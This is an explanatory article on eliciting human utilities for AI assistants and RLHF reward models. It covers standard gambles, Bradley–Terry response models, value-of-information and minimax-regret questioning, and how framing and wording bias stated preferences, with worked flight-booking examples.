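# Eliciting Human Preferences for AI Decision-Making: How Framing, Order and Question Format Change Stated Utilities

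## What does it mean to elicit a utility, and what does the standard method assume?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions and interpreting the answers. Decision analysts do this with patients facing hard medical choices, market researchers with consumers, and AI researchers with users of software that acts on someone's behalf. The standard method assumes that each person has a fixed set of utilities, numbers that express how much they value each possible outcome, and it treats each answer as evidence about those numbers. But people's answers also change with a question's wording, its place in the sequence and the answer format.

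Suppose a travel assistant must choose between two flights for someone. The first costs $300 and always lands on time. The second costs $180 and lands three hours late one time in five. The traveller ranks cheap and on time best, expensive and on time second, and cheap and three hours late worst. This ranking is complete, but it doesn't tell the assistant which flight to book. A guest on the way to a wedding and a tourist with a free weekend could both give that ranking and want different flights, because the choice depends on how much worse a delay is than a higher fare. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier made the general case for using numbers rather than rankings alone in *Elicitation of Factored Utilities* (AI Magazine, winter 2008).

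### Lotteries and the standard gamble

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The $180 flight is a lottery with an 80% chance of being cheap and on time and a 20% chance of being cheap and late. Its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the expected utility of the $180 flight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The $300 flight has only one outcome, so its expected utility is the utility the traveller assigns to "expensive and on time". That might be 0.95 for the wedding guest, in which case the assistant should book the $300 flight, or 0.6 for the tourist, in which case it should book the $180 flight.

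So the assistant needs that middle number, and the classical way to get it is the standard gamble. Say the outcomes are a seat in first class, in business class or in coach, and the traveller likes them in that order. The assistant offers business class for sure, or a gamble that gives first class with probability p and coach otherwise, and looks for the p at which the traveller does not care which one they get. Suppose that happens at a 70% chance of first class and a 30% chance of coach. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

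u(business) = 0.7 × u(first) + 0.3 × u(coach) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That 0.7 is a stated utility, a number computed from the respondent's answers. The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, and 0.7 is where business class lies between them for decisions that involve risk. It does not mean that business class gives 70% as much pleasure as first. The number also reflects the respondent's attitude to risk. A traveller who hates gambling will want a better chance of first class before giving up the sure seat, so the stated utility of business class will be higher.

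### Whole flights, and easier questions

Real flights differ in more than the cabin. With five attributes (price, departure time, stops, cabin, airline) and four levels of each, there are 1,024 possible flights, and nobody will sit through a standard gamble for every one. The usual shortcut is additive utility, which scores each attribute separately and takes a weighted sum:

u(flight) = λ₁v₁(price) + λ₂v₂(departure time) + … + λ₅v₅(airline).

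Each v runs from 0 for the worst level of its attribute to 1 for the best, and the weights λ sum to 1. Boutilier's lecture slides *Utility Elicitation* (2014) give the example of a car. Colour has weight 0.2, the number of doors 0.3 and engine power 0.5, so a red car (v = 1.0) with two doors (1.0) and 280 horsepower (0.7) has a utility of 0.85. For the flights, the shortcut leaves 14 numbers to find instead of 1,022 (one for every flight except the best and the worst).

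The analyst gets those 14 in two stages. The first finds the v's using standard gambles within one attribute, such as a guaranteed morning departure against a gamble between the best and worst departure times. The second finds the weights. The analyst picks a reference flight, changes one attribute to its best level and then to its worst, and finds the utility of each version using gambles over whole flights. The attribute's weight is the difference between the two utilities.

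Additive utility is exactly right only if the respondent cares about the odds on each attribute separately and not about how attributes combine. Suppose one coin toss decides between "cheap and on time" and "expensive and late", and another between "cheap and late" and "expensive and on time". Both tosses give an even chance of a low fare and an even chance of arriving on time, so a traveller with additive utility must be indifferent between them. Many people would prefer the second, because paying a lot and also arriving late feels like being cheated. Generalized additive models allow for this by assigning values to small groups of attributes, but then the analyst can no longer ask about one attribute without specifying the others.

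A more basic problem with the standard gamble is that hardly anyone knows their own indifference point well enough to say whether it is 70% or 64%. Boutilier describes this precision as unreasonable and uses bound queries instead. A bound query fixes the probability and requires only a yes or a no: "Would you take a certain seat in business class over a ticket with a 60% chance of first class and a 40% chance of coach?" A yes means the utility of business class is at least 0.6, and a no means it is at most 0.6. If each new question halves the remaining range, four answers narrow the utility to a range about 0.06 wide. The choice between the two flights at the start was effectively a bound query, because a traveller who books the $300 flight places its utility above 0.8.

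A comparison query leaves out probabilities: "Would you rather have the $180 flight with one stop or the $300 nonstop?" The answer shows which option has the larger weighted sum, but not how much larger it is. Picking one flight from a screen of ten gives nine such inequalities. Which question to ask next depends on how the system interprets each answer.

### From answers to numbers

Read literally, every answer rules out all the utility functions that contradict it, and one careless tap on a phone could exclude the truth for good. So most systems use a response model, a rule that links the person's utilities to the probability of each answer. The usual one for comparisons is

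P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

When the two options have equal utility, the respondent picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the respondent picks it 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and more than 99% for a gap of 5. Mistakes are therefore common between options of nearly equal value and rare between very unequal ones. In this model the respondent's consistency sets the unit of utility, so the scale that puts coach at 0 and first class at 1 can't be used directly. It would imply that the traveller chooses coach over first class 27% of the time, which is absurd for most people. To keep that scale, the gap has to be multiplied by a constant first. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities.

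Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Economists call it the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and the Elo system in chess uses a related formula to turn rating differences into odds of winning. One derivation assumes that, on each occasion, the respondent's impression of an option equals its utility plus a random disturbance, and that the respondent picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the human feedback used in AI training in these terms.

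That training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each output. They fit it so that the formula above, applied to the score differences, predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the AI system further to produce outputs with high scores.

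Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per answer on average. They could choose a clip, call the two equal, or report that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded the incomparable pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. They cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". The Bradley–Terry formula is still the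 most common basis for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### What the method takes for granted

Whether the respondent is a traveller or a paid annotator, the path from answers to utilities rests on five assumptions.

1. A preference exists before the question. The traveller already values business class at some level, and the question reads that level off.
2. Description invariance holds: two descriptions of the same outcome get the same answer. A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes the answers.
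3. Procedure invariance holds: different valid ways of asking reveal the same preference. A standard gamble, a string of bound queries and a straight choice should all agree.
4. Order does not matter. An order effect occurs when the sequence of the questions or options changes the answers.
5. Errors are random. The respondent slips now and then, in no particular direction.

The formula depends only on u(A) and u(B), so it also assumes that adding a third flight to the screen does not change the odds between the first two. A context effect occurs when the other options shown do change that choice. Preferences can also form a cycle, as when a traveller prefers flight A to B on price, B to C on stops, and C to A on departure time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways people depart from the Bradley–Terry model. No assignment of utilities can reproduce them,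 since u(A) would have to be larger than itself.

The two invariance assumptions are easy to miss because theorists seldom state them. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), say description invariance is so basic that decision theorists assume it tacitly instead of stating it as a testable axiom. A theorist who writes a flight as "80% on time, 20% late" has already assumed that "one in five of these flights is late" describes the same option. Procedure invariance comes from an analogy with physical measurement. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), compare eliciting a preference to finding the heavier of two objects on a pan balance. Objects have weights, so any sound instrument should rank them in the same order.

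*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a baseball joke, borrowed by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, that illustrates three views of what preferences are. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the first view, values exist as body temperature does, and people report them with some bias. On the second, people know their values as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people build a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. The difference matters for an assistant because if the traveller's value for business class already exists, better measurement will find it. If the traveller makes it up on the spot, two careful questions can produce two different numbers, with no true value to check them against.

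RLHF inherits the same assumption. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) spell out its implicit measurement model, in which each annotator has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and combining the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They consider this a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. Cases where an annotator has no view but answers anyway are harder. The formula does not distinguish someone who has weighed two responses and finds them equal from someone who is picking at random.

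The standard method depends most on the assumption that errors are random. If errors favour neither option, they tend to cancel out as more data is collected. Suppose a respondent is indifferent between two flights, but the wording of the question always favours A by as much as a utility gap of 0.5 would. They will choose A about 62% of the time. Ten answers might be too few to reveal this bias, but after a thousand the system will estimate with high confidence that A is better by 0.5. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, because people keep making errors even when one clip is far better. This keeps the predicted agreement from rising above 95%, but the added errors also favour neither option.

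### A standard for choosing and a theory of answering

Decision researchers distinguish three uses of expected utility. A normative model describes how an ideally consistent person would choose, a descriptive model predicts how people actually choose, and a prescriptive model guides people towards better choices, given their limits. Eliciting utilities for an AI assistant is prescriptive work.

The case for expected utility as a norm rests on axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from a handful of them in 1944. Tversky and Kahneman pick out four that matter and order them by how hard they are to reject:

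- cancellation: ignore any circumstance in which the options turn out the same, the most disputed of the four
- transitivity: no cycles, since a person who has them might pay for a series of swaps that ends at the starting point
- dominance: if one option is better in some circumstance and at least as good in all the others, take it
- invariance, which no theorist rejects.

Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no single theory of choice can be both an adequate norm and an accurate description of behaviour. They list the usual reasons for expecting a norm to predict behaviour: people generally pursue their goals effectively, especially with incentives and a chance to learn; competition weeds out those who don't; and axioms that look so sensible should describe sensible people. But they argue that departures from the norm are "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". When experiments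 contradicted cancellation or transitivity, theorists could weaken the axiom and keep one theory as both norm and description. They can't do the same with invariance, because hardly anyone would defend choosing differently when only the wording has changed.

The standard method uses expected utility theory twice. The assistant uses it to compute the best flight, which is reasonable. It also interprets the traveller's answers as the noisy output of someone who maximizes expected utility. This second use is a claim about psychology, and it can be false even if the first use is sound. A traveller can want the assistant to weigh fares against delays consistently and still give it inconsistent answers.

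## How does an interactive system choose its questions, and what does a biased answer cost?

An assistant booking one flight needs to know only enough about the traveller's utility function to pick a good flight, and every question uses up some of the traveller's patience. Interactive systems therefore ask a question, update a record of the utility functions the traveller might have, and repeat until another question isn't worth asking. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes two main ways of keeping that record. Bayesian elicitation gives each possible utility function a probability. Set-based elicitation keeps every utility function that fits the answers so far, without judging which are more likely.

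### Three flights, two possible travellers

The following hypothetical example is small enough to work by hand under both methods. There are three flights, and the traveller's utility function, in dollars, is either u1 or u2. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 on u1 and 0.4 on u2.

| Flight | Value under u1 | Value under u2 | Expected value | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Maximum regret |
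|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $350 | $380 | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| B | $200 | $650 | $380 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| C | $300 | $600 | $420 | $100 | $50 | $100 |

Flight C has the highest expected value, 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 600 = $420, although a traveller with u1 would prefer A and one with u2 would prefer B. If the assistant knew for certain which traveller it had, it would book that traveller's preferred flight and average 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 650 = $500. No question in this example can therefore be worth more than the difference, $80.

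### Asking for the largest expected gain

The Bayesian method scores a question by its expected value of information. This is the value of the best booking after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the value of the best booking now:

EVOI(question) = Σ P(answer) × max EU(flight, given the answer) − max EU(flight now).

Suppose that out of 100 travellers, 60 have u1 and 40 have u2. A traveller with u1 answers yes to some question with probability 0.8, and one with u2 answers yes with probability 0.1.

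- 52 say yes, 48 with u1 and 4 with u2. The probability of u1 rises from 0.60 to 48/52 = 0.92, and A becomes the best booking. These travellers get 48 × 400 + 4 × 350 = $20,600 between them.
- 48 say no, 12 with u1 and 36 with u2. The probability of u1 falls to 0.25, and B becomes the best booking. These travellers get 12 × 200 + 36 × 650 = $25,800.

The total is $46,400, or $464 each. Without the question everybody gets C, worth $420 on average, so the question is worth $44.

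The question is valuable only because an answer could change the booking. If C had stayed best after either answer, the question would have been worth nothing, however much it revealed about the traveller. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, turned this into a method for choosing questions about prenatal testing. Their decision model had 108 possible outcomes, combining factors such as the type of test, its result and a possible miscarriage. At each step, the system found the best testing strategy given its current probabilities, then looked for the bound query with the highest expected value of information. They proved that the best threshold for a bound query always lies at a utility where two strategies tie, so the system has to check only a limited number of thresholds.

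They tested the system on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women. With the looser of two stopping rules, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations fell short of the best strategy by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The thresholds in its questions were mostly far from the woman's own indifference point, which made the questions easier to answer. But the answers came from the stored utility functions, so the wording of the questions could not have influenced them.

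### Asking about whatever drives the worst case

Set-based elicitation needs no prior probabilities. The regret of booking a flight is the gap between its value and that of the best flight, for a given utility function. The maximum regret of flight x is the largest such gap over U, the set of utility functions still possible, and over every rival flight x′:

MR(x) = max over u in U, and over x′, of [u(x′) − u(x)].

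The system recommends the flight with the smallest maximum regret. In the example this is C again, because the traveller loses at most $100 by taking it. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) defines regret purely in terms of what the system doesn't know about the user, not how disappointed the user might feel.

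Critics often call minimax regret too cautious because it can let a very unlikely utility function decide the recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues respond that credible priors over utility functions are hard to obtain, while upper and lower bounds are much easier to get. They also mention procurement clients who wanted a guarantee that they would not "leave money on the table" and were not satisfied with a favourable average.

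The regret calculation can also be used to choose the next question. It identifies two options, the one the system would recommend and the rival that would make that recommendation look worst. The regret is high because the recommended option might be worth as little as its lower bound while the rival is worth as much as its upper bound. In Boutilier and colleagues' "current solution" strategy, the system finds the utility parameter with the widest range among those that affect the two options, and asks whether its true value is above or below the midpoint. If the answer raises the recommended option's lower bound or lowers the rival's upper bound, the regret between the two shrinks. They compared this strategy with always halving the widest range anywhere in the model. The latter guarantees a limit on the number of questions, but many of those questions concern features that don't affect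 the choice, and it did much worse in their simulations.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, scored each candidate question by multiplying the weight of the group of attributes it concerns, how strongly the parameter counts in the comparison between the two options, and half the width of the parameter's current range. They tested this on a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of their strategies cut maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The renters were again simulated, with utilities drawn at random.

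### The cost of asking, and planning one question ahead

A $44 question is worth asking only if the traveller values the time and effort of answering it at less than $44. Braziunas and Boutilier expect people to find it easier to compare two options than to weigh one against a lottery, and easier to think about a few attributes than about a whole car. They suggest scaling each question's score by a factor that reflects the effort its type requires. In their simulations, the easy comparison queries worked very well for the first ten questions or so and then fell behind bound queries.

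Most systems pick the question that would look best if it were the last one, which can work very badly. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05), but the system doesn't know which pair the user loves. It can choose any of six gambles, each an even chance between two neighbours, or a safe option worth about 0.75.

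If the system asks whether the user loves outcome 1, a yes leaves two possible pairs. The gamble on either is worth 0.95 if the pair is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, an average of 0.725, so the safe option is still better. After a no, the best gamble is worth only 0.5. Since no single answer changes the decision, every question has an expected value of zero, and a system that plans one step ahead takes the safe option without asking anything. But after a yes, one more question would identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95.

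Boutilier therefore treated the whole conversation as one planning problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard model of acting step by step when the true state of affairs is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step the system either asks a question, which costs something and brings a noisy answer, or makes the decision, which ends the process. If b stands for the current probabilities over utility functions, the value of being in that position is

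V(b) = the larger of: the expected utility of the best decision now, and the best over all questions of [ −cost + γ × Σ P(answer) × V(b after the answer) ],

where γ is a discount factor that makes later gains count for slightly less. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of the questions it opens up.

This formulation is right in principle but very hard to compute, because both the probability distributions over utility functions and the thresholds a bound query might use are continuous. Boutilier approximated V in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took more than three hours on the hardware of the time, though choosing each question afterwards took only hundredths of a second. The approximation was so loose that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. The usual compromise is still to look one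 question ahead.

Planning one question ahead now takes less computation for one important kind of question, in which the user picks from a set of options. Travel sites, for example, often show several flights at once and learn from which one the user picks. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, when planning one question ahead, the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best set to ask about, so a system doesn't have to trade good recommendations for informative questions. It can choose its question by finding a good set to recommend, which is the easier computation. The result also holds under two standard models of random error in the user's choices.

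### What a leading question costs

All the methods so far depend on the response model. In the three-flight example, the system assumes yes-rates of 0.8 and 0.1. In the next calculation, which is also hypothetical, the flight values and assumed yes-rates stay the same, and only the travellers' actual answers change.

Suppose u1 describes someone who cares most about punctuality, and the app asks whether arriving on time matters more than a low fare. A new version asks, "Do you want to avoid the risk of arriving late?" More people say yes to this wording, whichever utility function they have. The system still uses 0.8 and 0.1, so it still books A after a yes and B after a no. The table shows the results for 100 travellers.

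| Actual yes-rates (u1, u2) | Say yes and get A | Say no and get B | Average value | Real worth of the question | System's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10 | 48 with u1, 4 with u2: $20,600 | 12 with u1, 36 with u2: $25,800 | $464 | $44 | $44 |
| 0.95, 0.40 | 57 with u1, 16 with u2: $28,400 | 3 with u1, 24 with u2: $16,200 | $446 | $26 | $44 |
| 1.00, 0.70 | 60 with u1, 28 with u2: $33,800 | 0 with u1, 12 with u2: $7,800 | $416 | −$4 | $44 |

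In the second row, the flights are worth (57 × 400 + 16 × 350) + (3 × 200 + 24 × 650) = 28,400 + 16,200 = $44,600 in total. That is $446 per traveller, $26 more than booking C for everyone. In the third row, the travellers would have been better off on average if the assistant had booked C without asking. The loss falls on the 28 travellers with u2 who said yes, because each gets a flight worth $350 to them when C would have been worth $600.

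The leading question in the last row is less informative because nearly everybody says yes to it, and the system also misreads the answers. A system using the true rates would book C after a yes, since 60 × 300 + 28 × 600 = $34,800 is more than A's $33,800. It would book B after a no, for an average of $426, which would make the question worth $6. Of the $48 drop from $44 to −$4, $38 therefore comes from the lost information and $10 from the misreading, so better response models can recover only the $10.

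The system's own estimate stays at $44 throughout, because it computes that figure from its assumed rates before anyone answers. A company with many customers might notice the problem in its records, since it expected 52% to say yes and in the third row 88% do. No mix of u1 and u2 travellers could produce 88% under the assumed rates, which top out at 80%. The milder shift is much harder to catch, because it produces 73% yes answers, exactly what the company would expect if 90% of its customers had u1. The company would naturally respond by raising its prior on u1, and would then book even more people on the wrong flight.

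### Random error and systematic shift

An unreliable respondent can reduce a question's value as much as leading wording can. If the wording is neutral but travellers are distracted half the time and then tap yes or no at random, the yes-rates become 0.65 for u1 and 0.30 for u2. By the same arithmetic, asking a single question is then worth just $2, less than asking the milder of the two leading questions once.

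The difference appears when the system asks more questions of the same type. Under its response model, every yes multiplies the odds of u1 over u2 by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and every no multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. For example, a traveller who really has u2 might give ten separate answers in typical proportions, with the odds starting at 1.5 to 1 in favour of u1.

- Answering as the system assumes, the traveller says yes once and no nine times. The odds end at about 63,000 to 1 for u2.
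- Distracted half the time, the traveller says yes three times and no seven times. The odds end at about 49 to 1 for u2, so the system still gets there, only more slowly.
- Faced with the stronger leading question, the traveller says yes seven times and no three times. The odds end at about 35,000 to 1 for u1.

Further answers from a u2 traveller move the system towards the true utility function if the yes-rate is below about 42%, and towards the wrong one if it is above. The milder leading question has a yes-rate of 40%, just below that threshold, so the odds are still close to even after ten answers. The system would need a great many more to identify the right function.

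A real system would ask a traveller ten different questions rather than repeat one, because a traveller who remembered the previous answer would probably just give it again. The effect of bias then depends on whether the questions share a slant. If some happen to favour punctuality and others a low fare, the slants partly cancel, like random errors, but they add up if every question comes from the same template. They also add up in a reward model fitted to thousands of human judgments that all lean one way.

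Boutilier's planning model allows for wrong answers by including fixed probabilities of a false yes and a false no, set at 3% in the experiments. This accounts for a distracted traveller's occasional mistakes, but not for wording that makes false yeses much more common than 3%.

### An answer that cannot be taken back

In the Bayesian calculation above, a misleading yes leaves u2 with some probability, which later answers could in principle raise again. Set-based systems treat each answer as a hard constraint and delete every utility function that conflicts with it, so later answers usually can't restore a function deleted by mistake. Some Bayesian systems also treat answers as hard constraints. Chajewska and colleagues, for example, cut off the part of the distribution on the side of the threshold that the answer rules out.

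Suppose a set-based assistant treats a yes as proof that the traveller's utility function is u1. Then u1 is the only function left in the set, A has a maximum regret of $0, and the assistant books A with a guarantee that no flight could be better. If the traveller's true function is u2 and the wording nudged them into saying yes, B would have been worth $300 more to them than A. The guarantee fails because it covers only the functions still in the set, and the biased answer removed u2.

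With a longer series of questions, the mistake is harder to see. Suppose an assistant searches for a traveller's utility for business class, which is 0.7, by repeatedly halving the range. It first asks whether the traveller would take business class for sure over an even chance of first class or coach. The truthful answer is yes, but the question makes the gamble sound so attractive that the traveller says no, and the upper bound drops to 0.5. The next three questions are neutral, with thresholds of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the traveller truthfully says yes to each. The assistant ends up with a range of 0.4375 to 0.5, which looks precise, but the true value is 0.2 above its upper bound.

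A person reading these answers might find the unbroken run of yeses suspicious, but the assistant can't check them because it never again asks about anything above 0.5. Boutilier and colleagues point out that none of their strategies ever asks a question that could get an inconsistent answer. This saves questions, since a consistent respondent would only confirm what the system had already inferred. But it also prevents the system from detecting its own mistake, and it means that the consistency of the answers is no evidence that they were sound.

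A less brittle approach is to let answers be wrong by a limited amount. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for high-stakes decisions and applied it to a Los Angeles agency that allocates scarce housing to homeless people and has to weigh efficiency against fairness. The method assumes that the errors in the answers lie within a set fixed beforehand, and it chooses questions and recommendations for the worst case in that set. The direction of the errors doesn't matter, so the method can protect against a slanted question as well as a careless answer, as long as the errors stay within the limits. But the limits are hard to set. If they are too tight, the method can still rule out the person's true preferences. If they are loose, each answer rules out very little, and according to the paper, a typical survey can ask only about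 ten questions before respondents tire.

### Fixed and truthful, still

Researchers have long known about these problems and mostly set them aside. Boutilier and colleagues call their perspective "rather rigid" and leave out framing, the construction of preferences and inconsistent users, believing that their techniques can be built into systems that handle these issues. Braziunas and Boutilier end by calling for experiments on framing and ordering effects with human decision makers, and user studies of regret-based systems followed. Viappiani and Boutilier describe the assumption of a "true" utility function as a methodological convenience. They accept that people often construct preferences while deciding, but argue that a system needs methods for uncovering preferences either way. Their argument is fair up to a point, because a preference that someone has just constructed can still guide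 a booking. But if the question helped construct that preference, the system's choice of question influenced the user as well as gathering information.

Newer work makes equally strong assumptions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) deals with databases that have a hundred or more attributes, such as housing listings. In the paper's survey of 30 people, more than 80% considered at most five attributes when comparing options, so the system first tries to find the few that matter to the user. It shows two houses at a time, described by up to seven attributes. The user either picks one or indicates that none of these attributes matters, in which case the system discards them all. If only three of 100 attributes matter, 15 questions leave at most 21 attributes. The method typically finishes in fewer than 30 questions, while earlier methods often needed over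 1,000.

That speed depends on a fixed utility function and error-free answers. If a buyer says that a screen of attributes doesn't matter because the energy rating on it meant nothing to them at that moment, the system drops up to seven attributes for the rest of the search. Liao and colleagues cite evidence that people often form preferences while deciding. They give this as a reason to show buyers concrete houses instead of asking them to choose attributes in advance, but their model keeps each buyer's weights fixed throughout the search.

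## How does the wording of an outcome change the stated utility?

The three-flight example used invented yes-rates to show the loss a leading question could cause. Real yes-rates come from experiments that describe the same options to two groups of people in different words.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a program that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the sure program. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. Under the sure program, 400 people would die, and the gamble had a one-third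 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure program.

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both groups seem to have had the same choice. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have answered differently if given the other questionnaire.

The experiment recorded only choices, but its question has the form of a bound query. If "all 600 die" has utility 0 and "all 600 live" has utility 1, most choices in the first group imply a utility above 1/3 for "200 live and 400 die", and most in the second group imply one below 1/3. A system that fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to each group's pooled answers would place the sure program 0.94 ahead of the gamble in the first group and 1.27 behind it in the second. The difference is 2.2, compared with a wording bias of only 0.5 in the earlier example of two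 equally good flights.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery kills some patients immediately but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does.

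| Out of 100 people | Surgery, survival wording | Radiation, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Radiation, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 live | 100 live | 10 die | 0 die |
| By one year | 68 alive | 77 alive | 32 dead | 23 dead |
| By five years | 34 alive | 22 alive | 66 dead | 78 dead |

Of the 217 respondents given the survival wording, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 given the mortality wording. According to Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or business students trained in statistics than for the patients. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a later study that also found doctors as prone to framing as patients.

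In all three groups, surgery also became more attractive when the questionnaire named the treatments instead of leaving them unlabelled, and when it gave life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, predicts such shifts. It keeps the sum of values multiplied by weights, but makes different assumptions about what people value and how they weight it.

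In expected utility theory people value final outcomes, whereas in prospect theory they value gains and losses from a reference point, which the wording can move. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of someone at a racetrack who has already lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if they measure from the money they have now, but a chance to break even or a total loss of $150 if they measure from the start of the day. The second view makes the bet more tempting, and long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

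The reference point can come from experience instead of language. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes an experiment in which starlings chose between four food pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Some birds had learned to expect one pellet, so every result was a gain, and others had learned to expect seven, so every result was a loss. The birds' choices shifted between gains and losses much as people's do.

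The value function describes how much a gain or loss of size x matters. With the typical parameters from the 1992 version of the theory, it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each additional unit of gain or loss count slightly less. In the disease problem, saving 200 people is therefore worth more than a third as much as saving 600, because (200/600)^0.88 = 0.38. This favours the sure program. Losing 400 people is more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, because (400/600)^0.88 = 0.70, and this favours the gamble.

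The same numbers give the answers to a standard gamble. In the "saved" wording, a respondent is indifferent between the sure outcome and the gamble when the chance of saving everyone is 0.38. In the "die" wording, the same respondent is indifferent when the chance of losing everyone is 0.70, which leaves a 0.30 chance of saving everyone. So one person gives the same outcome a utility of 0.38 when the question says "saved" and 0.30 when it says "die".

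People also weight probabilities unevenly in prospect theory. The 1992 version replaces a probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Small probabilities count for more than their face value and large ones for less, with a jump at certainty. Tversky and Kahneman's monetary gambles, some of them played for real, illustrate the jump. Offered $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, 78% of respondents took the $30. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, so that the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30 gamble. Expected utility theory requires the same choice both times. With the formula, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.61 against 1 for certainty, whereas a 20% chance has about 90% of the weight of a 25% chance. Since $30 is worth about 70% as much as $45 on the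 value function, the prediction flips.

Adding these weights to the disease problem drives the two stated utilities further apart.

| Predicted utility of "200 live, 400 die" | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | one number | the same number |
| Curved value function only | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| With probability weighting as well | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The 2.25 in the value function represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates with an average of 1.955, which means losses count roughly twice as much as equal gains. Loss aversion doesn't affect the calculation above, because the "die" wording makes every outcome a loss and the multiplier cancels out. It matters when a gamble could leave someone either better or worse off than the reference point. With a multiplier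 of 2.25, and ignoring probability weighting, a person would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win about $250.

The wording of a standard gamble can easily make one of its outcomes a loss. Suppose a traveller values business class exactly halfway between coach and first, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. If the assistant says, "You have a seat in business class. Would you give it up for a chance at first?", then ending up in coach becomes a loss. If p is the probability of getting first, the traveller is indifferent when p × 0.5 = (1 − p) × 2 × 0.5, which gives p = 0.67. The assistant then records a utility of 0.67 for business class instead of 0.5. Some analysts adjust standard-gamble answers to correct for this.

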